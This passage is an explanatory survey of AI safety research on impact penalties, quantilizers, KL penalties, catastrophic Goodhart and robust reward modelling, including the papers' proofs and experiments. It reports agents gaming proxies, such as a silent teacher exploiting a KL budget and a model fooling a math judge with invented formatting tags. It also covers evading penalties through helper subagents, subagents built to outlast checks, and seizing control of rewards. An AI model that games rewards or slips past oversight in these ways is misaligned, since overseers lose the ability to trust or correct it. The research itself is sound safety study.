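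Critics also doubted whether the new version would do anything useful. An agent told to put a strawberry on a plate should do it without taking over the world, but they suspected that this agent would either take over the world or do nothing, depending on λ. This is the jump shown in the table above.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes attainable utility preservation one of five objectives in a strict order. The agent should first defer to humans, then keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, limit its impact and, last, do its task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a breach of any other objective. Ranking alone would not stop the helper, because a plan with a measured impact of zero passes at any rank. Deference might, because the agent has to propose each action and wait for approval, which lets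 a person ask what the robot parts are for.

Nayebi's definitions let an agent start another one only through a "spawn" command, and the new agent inherits the same five objectives. This works for software that launches copies of itself under its designers' control, but not obviously for a robot that bolts parts together or pushes a boulder. Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary existing agent is safe. For any computer program, one could build an agent that sits idle unless the program finishes running, and then does something catastrophic. A perfect safety test could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do. Checking an agent for a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent can be programmed to wait until the check is over.

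*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals in the penalty with a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores. This bears more directly on Armstrong's example because an overseer's score need not depend on what the agent itself could do, so an overseer that recognized the assembly of a new robot could penalize it.

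Overman and Bayati also adjust λ automatically. If the designers tolerate violations on 5% of turns and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.095 after each violation and falls by 0.005 after each clean turn. They prove that the long-run rate of violations settles at or below the tolerated rate, even if an adversary picks the situations. In a modified test of software repair, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them, and violations stayed close to the tolerated rate.

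The guarantee assumes that violations stay low when the agent always chooses the cautious default, as it does once λ is high enough. A helper that is already operating breaks this assumption, because it can keep doing damage even if the agent chooses the default on every turn. If nobody connects the damage to the agent, every turn counts as free of violations and λ drifts down. So the method depends on overseers catching the helper while the agent is building it.

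All of these repairs move away from Turner's original hope of measuring impact without reference to human values. Krakovna had come to doubt that this was possible by 2021, saying in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people want. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. It proposes instead to test each action first for harm to the people it affects, and to consider other objectives only among the actions that pass. The agent couldn't evade such a test by using a helper if the test counted harm from any source, as Armstrong and Levinstein's variables do, but somebody would have to specify what counts as harm.

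## What does staying close to trusted behaviour guarantee?

The designer of an impact penalty eventually has to specify what counts as power or harm. With a reference distribution, the designer can instead choose a range of behaviour they trust, such as the things a competent person might do in the agent's place. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by the proxy, and a short proof shows that this limits the damage whatever is wrong with the proxy. The KL penalty, which language model developers use, has no such proof, and under some conditions it gives no protection at all.

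### The quantilizer's bound

Suppose that a fraction c of the choices in the reference distribution would be catastrophic. The quantilizer draws only from the top fraction q, in the original proportions, so every option it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before. (If several options tie at the edge, the agent keeps only part of their probability, so none of them gains more than this.) In the worst case all the catastrophic options are among those it keeps. Together they had probability c, and now they have

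P(catastrophe) ≤ c / q

If the reference is catastrophic one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantilizer is catastrophic at most one time in 10,000.

V does not appear in the bound. It determines which options the agent keeps, and the proof already assumes that the agent keeps the worst ones, so even a V designed to do as much harm as possible could not push the probability above c/q. The bound therefore holds even if a rule's loopholes lie where V is highest.

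The bound also covers the helper robot, without anyone having to define a subagent. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximizer if doing so is rare in the reference distribution. If a person with the same job would build an unsupervised machine and leave it to do the work one time in a million, the 1% quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000.

The bound is tight. In the earlier example of a million plans, a 1% quantilizer picked an extreme plan about 1% of the time, which is as often as the bound allows (0.01% divided by 1%).

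The same argument works for costs of any size. The expected cost of a 10% quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the reference, and that of a 1% quantilizer is at most 100 times. No other method with the same guarantee can score higher on V. If a method made some option more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, all the hidden cost might come from that option, which would break the guarantee. The best method is therefore quantilization, which makes the highest-scoring options exactly 1/q times as likely and never picks the rest. A commenter under *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, considers this theorem the important part of the work, because staying near a safe policy is already a common idea in training language models.

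The commenter also notes that drawing N options from the reference and taking the best is simpler and almost as good. If each draw has a chance c of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one of N is catastrophic is at most N × c, so the best of 100 has the same upper limit on catastrophic risk as a 1% quantilizer.

### What the bound takes for granted

Calculating the ceiling requires an upper limit on c, the probability that a choice from the reference is catastrophic. If testers watch 10,000 choices from the reference and see no catastrophe, they can be 95% confident only that c is below about 0.03%. With q at 1%, that gives a ceiling of 3%. Showing with the same confidence that c is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a catastrophe.

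The bound also doesn't protect against common mistakes, because it reaches 100% when c is as large as q. If the reference gives a wrong answer a third of the time, no choice of q protects against wrong answers. The bound also covers only a single choice. Over ten choices in a row at q = 10%, the agent can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference.

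Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee survives if the designer cares about average results as well as catastrophes. Suppose V sometimes overestimates U and never underestimates it, and that under the reference it overestimates by k on average. Then

average U ≥ average V − k/q

The table applies this to a reference whose V scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

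| q | Average V | Guaranteed average U if k = 0.05 | Guaranteed average U if k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −2.33 | 2.17 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −46.63 | −1.63 |

Of these settings, 10% is best with the larger error and 1% is best with the smaller one. The designer still has to decide how hard the agent should optimize, and the right choice depends on how wrong V is. The x + 2y example had the same difficulty, but it is milder here because k is an average over ordinary behaviour, which people can observe.

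The guarantee disappears if V can also underestimate U without limit. For example, if 1% of ordinary actions do 50 points of harm and another 1% do 50 points of good, and V registers neither, the reference looks harmless on average. But if the harmful actions happen to score highest on V, a 1% quantilizer picks only those. MIRI notes the same weakness in cases where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. The reference's harms therefore have to be rare or small when counted without the benefits that offset them, even if it does well on average.

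Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using human play as the reference. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning. The third is pinball, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed all three. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

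The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game. In the hopping game, the 1% quantilizer also beat plain imitation of the human players by a wide margin, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applies only to pinball, because it is the only one of the three games in which the proxy never underestimates, and quantilizers did not help most there. The agents also had to learn their reference from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games, which adds errors that the proof does not account for.

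### The KL penalty

The KL divergence between the agent's distribution P and the reference P₀ is

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / P₀(x) )

where the sum runs over every option x. It is the average, over what the agent actually does, of the logarithm of how much likelier the agent has made it. With natural logarithms, changing a fair coin into one that lands heads 60% of the time gives a KL of 0.02. If the agent ever does something the reference never does, the KL is infinite. With β in place of 1/λ, the agent's objective is to maximize E[V] − β · KL(P ‖ P₀), and the solution given earlier takes only a few lines to prove. Define

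P*(x) = P₀(x) · e^(V(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P₀(x) · e^(V(x)/β) over all options. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(P ‖ P*)

The first term does not depend on P. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P equals P*. So P* is the best the agent can do.

Unlike the quantilizer, this agent responds to the size of V as well as its ranking, but it still inherits mistakes in the ranking. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that if two options are equally likely under the reference and V ranks them the wrong way round, the agent will prefer the worse one.

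A KL budget also limits the probability of a catastrophe much less than a cap on probability ratios does. A 1% quantilizer has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6. An agent with the same budget and no cap could raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to about 38%. Even with a budget of 0.01, it could raise the probability to about 0.16%, which is 16 times the quantilizer's ceiling of 0.01%. The KL is an average, so a drastic change in the probability of something the agent rarely does barely affects it.

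Even when the penalty prevents gaming, it can hold back learning. He et al. trained image generators, for which a typical proxy is whether software can read the words in the picture. Without a penalty, the models produced noisy, unrealistic images with legible text. With a uniform penalty, they learned slowly and stayed close to a mediocre reference model. He et al. therefore penalize only the 10% or so of images that the proxy ranks far above where two other reward models rank them, and they report that this is enough to prevent the gaming. But a bad image that all three models rank highly receives no penalty, so the rule for choosing which images to penalize is itself a proxy, though one based on more information.

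### When extreme scores are not rare enough

The formula for P* assumes that Z is finite. Whether it is depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A random variable X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Bell curves are light-tailed, while stock-market returns are a familiar heavy-tailed case. If V is heavy-tailed under the reference, Z is infinite for every β, and no penalty of this form is strong enough to produce a best policy.

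In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to training on human feedback. They write the proxy reward as V = U + X, where U is the true reward and X is the error. They prove that if V is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average of V and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within that divergence from the reference.

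Raising the chance of a rare outcome from c to p adds roughly p · log(p/c) to the KL divergence and p times the outcome's score to the average score. The KL divergence per extra point of average score is therefore about log(p/c) divided by the outcome's score. If scores follow a bell curve, the logarithm grows with the square of the score, so more extreme outcomes require more KL divergence per point. If scores have a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the score, so the KL divergence per point falls towards zero as outcomes become more extreme.

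Suppose that under the reference the chance of a score above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1, which makes the average score 2. The average of the scores above any level is then twice that level. An agent can raise its average to 22 in any of these ways:

| Scores it makes more likely | Chance under the reference | New chance | KL | How far the same KL can move the mean of a standard bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
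| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.145 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |
| Above 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

Raising β doesn't help. At β = 1,000, the middle row has a penalty of 0.15 points and a score gain of 20. The agent can also gain more while keeping the KL small. If it makes scores above 100 million happen one time in 100,000, its average score rises to about 2,000 at a KL of 0.00024.

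The last column shows the effect on the true objective, U. If U follows a standard bell curve under the reference, a KL of 0.00015 can raise its average by at most 0.017, whatever the agent does, even though the proxy has gone up by 20. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the reward grows without limit while the result is no better than the base model's. They prove that this can also happen with a language model, because the model builds its text one piece at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

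The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty the reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, which might still leave room for U to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL near a fixed target, which is common. An agent trained this way might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it games the reward, and how severely. Gaming the reward more severely uses little of the KL budget. Once the reward from gaming is large, the agent loses less reward by letting quality slip than by gaming less often, so quality falls back to the base model's level.

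A designer could avoid heavy tails by capping the reward. That works well when the exact size of the reward doesn't matter, and researchers have long clipped the rewards for Atari games to between −1 and 1. But a cap can introduce an error of its own when size does matter. An agent that trades stocks with clipped profits can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

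### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if U and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and U has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average U grow without limit. Suppose U and the error follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 1 and 4. The optimal policy raises the average of each by its variance divided by β.

| β | Average U | Average error | Average V |
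|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Four-fifths of the apparent progress is error at every setting, yet the true objective keeps rising and over-optimization never begins.

Independence between the error and U matters as much as light tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U follows a standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when U is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average for every value of U. But an option that scores 10 is almost certainly one with an ordinary U and a large error, because an error of 9 or 10 is far more likely than a U of 10. However high a score the agent requires, the average U of the options that qualify never gets much above 1.

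Independence probably fails in practice. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that the true objective fell as optimization against a reward model continued. Kwa and colleagues' best explanation is that people dislike the features that produce large errors.

Heavy tails also limit what a quantilizer can achieve. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that chooses at random among all the options with V above some threshold, which amounts to quantilization with a q that shrinks as the threshold rises. Suppose U follows a standard bell curve and the independent error has the 1/x² tail from before. The average U is then about 0.2 with q at 1%, and about 0.02 with q at 0.01%. If the error followed a standard bell curve instead, the averages would be about 1.9 and 2.8. The c/q bound still limits the agent's expected harm in the heavy-tailed case, but the harder the agent selects, the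 closer it comes to doing no better than the reference.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. One was built on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random text, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, though it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings did.

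Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Gaming these models in this way therefore gained little for the divergence it required. But they could not search all possible texts, and both models are old and small by current standards.

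Newer measurements mostly agree for ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The upper tails were close to those of a bell curve, even where the rest of the distribution was lopsided. The evidence is thin, however. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a standard model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates changed with the cut-off used to define it. A cut-off set too low biases the estimate by including too much of the middle of the distribution. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes this problem in its own method, which estimates the tail separately for each prompt.

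A tail that looks light in random samples may also look different once an agent searches it. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to exploit flaws in a recent reward model by feeding it strings that need not make sense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a bell curve's. The reward kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This is the failure that the penalty is supposed to prevent, but it doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem concerns tails under the reference, not under a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward model.

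In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model improved at first and then collapsed. A quantilizer would have behaved the same before and after the change, because it uses only the ranking. Divergences that penalize large probability ratios more than KL does were also more robust.

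The most recent measurements suggest that researchers have paid too much attention to heavy tails and too little to independence. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

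This is enough to cause over-optimization even when both sets of scores follow bell curves. Suppose correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. In a single comparison the correct answer wins 73% of the time. As the number of answers grows, the highest score depends less on the averages and more on the spread. Yano and colleagues give a rough formula for the number at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

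n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Here it is about 260. With enough answers, the top-scoring one is almost always wrong. The c/q bound doesn't help, because wrong answers are common under the reference. A heavy tail isn't always harmful, though. If the correct answers have the heavier tail, choosing the highest score works better as the number of answers grows.

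Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a rule for when to stop. Their program draws at least 32 answers, separates the scores into two overlapping bell curves, treats the higher one as the correct answers and stops once the number of answers passes the estimated n*. With the most easily gamed reward model, this improved accuracy on the problems where further sampling did harm, and it saved computation. The rule depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, which the program cannot check as it runs. When that is false, the program treats the wrong answers as the correct ones, and its estimate of when to stop is meaningless.

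## What goes wrong when the trusted behaviour is itself learned from data?

Limiting how far an agent can move from a reference distribution protects people only if the reference behaves the way trusted people do. Nobody can write down the probability of everything a trusted person might do next, so designers train a model to imitate trusted people and use that model as the reference. For a chatbot, the reference is usually a language model that learned to predict human text. Designers hope that keeping the agent close to the model also keeps it close to the people the model imitates.

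Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use coins to show how this can fail. Let heads stand for some disaster. The trusted person is a coin that never lands heads. The imitator has seen only a limited number of tosses and cannot exclude heads, so it gives heads a probability of, say, 0.5%. The agent copies the imitator exactly. The three divergences are then

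- KL(person ‖ imitator) = 0.005
- KL(agent ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(agent ‖ person) = infinite

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences in a row can add up to a large one. Training an imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, which keeps the imitator from giving low probability to things people often do, but barely penalizes it for giving small probabilities to things people never do. Quantilizers built on an imitator have the same problem, because their c/q bound then depends on how often the imitator causes a catastrophe. With the coin's 0.5% and q at 1%, the bound is 50%, even though the person's own rate is zero.

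### A one-time price

An agent that only copied the imitator would cause the disaster once in 200 tosses, but one that maximizes a reward has a reason to seek out the imitator's errors. Cohen and colleagues prove that it will be able to use some of them.

They assume the best imitator imaginable. It considers every computer program that might be producing the people's actions, starts by giving each program a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and updates on what the people do. Ray Solomonoff devised this method of prediction in the 1960s. No computer can carry it out in full, but it is a standard formal model of careful, open-minded reasoning. The proof then goes as follows:

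1. Take any program that has predicted the people well so far, and pick a simple event E that has never happened, such as the agent being about to email the White House.
2. Write a twin of that program. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts actions that earn close to the maximum reward. It needs some extra code to describe E, the reward and how close to the maximum to get, plus a small fixed amount for the search. Call the extra length Δ bits.
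3. The twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the probability of the original. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, and no amount of data can have changed the ratio.
4. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give a probability of at least about 2^−Δ to the people suddenly becoming reward maximizers.
5. An agent that behaves normally until E and then maximizes reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, however long it carries on.

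In the last step, the penalty on each action surprisingly stops adding up, because the imitator keeps updating its beliefs. Suppose the twins hold 0.1% of the imitator's belief when E happens, and each action is a choice among ten options. The twins predict the next action with certainty, while the original programs give it a probability of 10%.

| Action after E | Belief in the twins beforehand | Probability the imitator gives to the agent's action | KL added |
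|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 2.22 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 50% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 91% | 92% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Each reward-seeking action is evidence for the twins, so by the sixth the imitator expects only reward-seeking actions. The total divergence from the imitator therefore never exceeds the logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. If the originals are right about the people, the divergence from the people grows by 2.3 with every action and reaches 230 after a hundred.

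More training data barely helps. The amount of data does not appear in the theorem's bound, and it matters only because simple events get used up, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life. Makers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, because they keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

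The theorem matters only if near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because the surest way to keep a reward at its maximum may be to take control of it and stop people from interfering. The theorem also shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward and a small penalty exists, and a weak agent might never find it. Real language models also differ from Solomonoff's predictor, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that if ideally careful prediction goes wrong, we should expect trouble as real systems become more careful.

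### The silent teacher

They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the reference. After each student reply, the agent earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (word fragments).

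The usual fixed penalty on KL did not work. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the agent so that its total KL over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 (in the natural-logarithm units used above). This limit is stricter than normal industry practice.

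With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half a point, and silent exchanges are short, so many of them fit into 256 tokens. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges, which again used budget only once. With a budget of 10, it produced the pattern less reliably, but it used nearly the whole budget trying.

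A language model judge, comparing pairs of conversations, preferred the unmodified model to the budget-20 agent 88.7% of the time and to the budget-10 agent 84.7% of the time. Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation left the share of empty turns about the same at a budget of 10 and raised it at 20, so a low KL per token offers little reassurance when the conversation is long.

A budget of 10 is enough to let the agent always do something that the imitator does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the safeguard failed even though the agent stayed within its limit, because the limit was measured from the imitator and the agent's behaviour was further than that from human writing. The harm was slight,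 since the teacher would only seem condescending. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested, because silence would be simple whether or not it maximized the reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair changes the imitator and keeps the KL limit. Cohen had earlier designed a pessimistic imitator with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example:

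| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 30% |

The minimums add up to 70%, and the imitator uses the remaining 30% to ask a person what to do. If the set includes the correct model of the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a limit on the first is also a limit on the second. The imitator therefore gives probability zero to anything the people would never do, and an agent under any finite limit cannot do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

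This method requires human supervision. The set of models must be large enough to contain the correct one with high confidence, and a larger set means more disagreement and more questions. The earlier work proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so questions become rare, but there can still be many of them. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps. An agent that stays this close to human behaviour also can't do some of what a superhuman agent could. The biggest problem is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator or a trustworthy approximation to it, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Where catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to recommend even a handful of separately trained models as a substitute, because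 all of those models might omit the possibility that matters.

### Which distance?

Another response is to keep the ordinary imitator but measure distance from it differently, though not every other measure is better. Total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, treats a 1% chance of something the people never do like any other 1% shift. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the distance is measured from the people themselves instead of an imitator.

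*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the usual KL penalty, one of which is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence. This is the average of P/P₀ over what the agent does, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises far more slowly. Making a one-in-1,000 behaviour certain gives a KL of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. The change would make the penalty for the switch in Cohen's theorem much larger, but the penalty would still be fixed, and a long enough stream of rewards could outweigh it.

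They also compare how often the agent and the reference end up in each situation, not just which actions they choose there, because small differences in action can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent whose proxy counts the cost of insulin can give slightly less insulin than the reference at every step. The actions look nearly the same, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

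Their guarantee starts from how designers choose proxies. A proxy usually looks good because it tracks the true objective in ordinary behaviour, so Laidlaw and colleagues assume that V and U have a correlation of r across the situations the reference visits, and allow them to differ without limit elsewhere. Measuring gains over the reference in standard deviations, they prove that

gain in U ≥ (gain in V − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

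If r is 0.8, V has gained 1 and the chi-squared divergence is also 1, then U has gained at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the agent may be doing worse than the reference. The designer can therefore use the formula to see when a gain in V no longer guarantees a gain in U. But this requires a value for r, which nobody can measure without some access to U, and the correlation has to hold over the imitator's behaviour, including its errors.

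They tested the method in five settings. The figures are the true reward, so higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Fault in the proxy | No safeguard | Reference | KL between actions | Chi-squared between situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
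| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes care | Rewards saving money on insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | A small reward model replaces a larger one | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

A chatbot's reply counts as a single action, so for chatbots the two ways of comparing behaviour are the same and only the choice of divergence differs. The chi-squared safeguard held in all five, but its gains varied widely. An agent trained directly on the true reward scored −43.4 in diabetes care and −2.65 in the pandemic, so the safeguarded agent got most of the possible improvement in the first case and only about a ninth of it in the second. The table's results are also better than real use would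 give, because they show each method at its best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by looking at the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption about correlation and ask for the best policy against the worst true objective that fits it. For any policy, they work out which objective with a correlation of r would make that policy look worst, and they train the agent to do well on that one. The new guarantee is

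gain in U ≥ r · (gain in V) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in V)²)

In the example where r is 0.8 and the gain and divergence are both 1, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8. The old formula penalized the agent for all its movement away from the reference, including the part that follows V. With a divergence of 4, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in the earlier method. No program can calculate exactly how much more often the agent visits a situation than the reference does, so a second neural network estimates it during training. The theorem covers the exact divergence, not one based on these estimates. The original program updated the network only a few times per round, so its estimates lagged behind the agent, which kept visiting situations that the reference never reached and that should have incurred an enormous penalty.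 More training for the network greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and diabetes simulations, the network's estimates showed no such visits for any agent, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the network may simply have been unable to detect them.

In the same five settings, the new agents did better than the earlier ones in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. The worst-case scores leave out situations that the reference never visits, which the paper counts separately, because the assumed correlation doesn't limit how low the reward can fall there. A variant that assumes the true objective is a weighted sum of known features did best when the features were right, but did worse when the true objective contained features missing from training. The safeguard worked when its assumption held, but a designer still has to guess the correlation r. Liu and colleagues chose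 values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case score.

A third option is to measure distance by content. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each answer into a short numerical summary that keeps only what predicts people's preferences. They report that, across four language models and 15 datasets, the summaries of answers that game the reward are outliers compared with those of the starting model's answers. They therefore penalize outliers instead of unlikely words. This lets the agent phrase things in new ways, and the method does better than the standard reward model in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The penalty would miss an answer that gamed the reward if its summary were not an outlier.

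### Making the reward more cautious

Several later experiments copy the design that Leo Gao and colleagues used in 2022, in which the agent optimizes against a small reward model and a larger one stands in for the true objective.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) try to remove the need for a distance penalty by making the reward model pessimistic. They draw 64 answers from a model, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and adjust the reward model to score such winners lower while still agreeing with the human comparisons it learned from. They repeat this until the reward model gives high scores only where the data support them. They then train a small language model, Pythia-1B, to summarize posts, and a larger model judges how often its summaries beat human ones.

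| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

The ordinary reward model collapsed without its penalty, and the pessimistic one did not. Picking the best of 64 answers can move a model by a KL of at most 4.2, while the final agent moved by 114, so the pessimism held up under much more optimization than the best-of-64 search that produced it. But the result was no better in practice than an ordinary reward with a well-chosen penalty (40.8% against 40.2%), and the agent was a small model that optimized for a limited time. A stronger agent might find answers unlike any that appear in 64 random draws.

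Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that gamed answers often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change would lose most of the score. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training adjusts the agent, tends to be large near such peaks. The researchers therefore penalize the size of the gradient instead of using a KL penalty. This steers training toward broad plateaus, where the reward is more likely to be accurate.

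The clearest test used school mathematics problems, with a weak language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but the agent learned to fool it with many brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows the share of test problems that the agent actually solved.

| Training | Smaller agent (0.5 billion parameters) | Larger agent (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
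| No safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty held up here. It also beat the KL penalty on general instructions, in tests that compared reference answers with those of models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The theory behind the method assumes that actions are continuous, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that if a proxy has a broad plateau in the wrong place, the method could steer the agent towards it, and a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring. They saw no such plateaus, but their agents did not search very hard for them.

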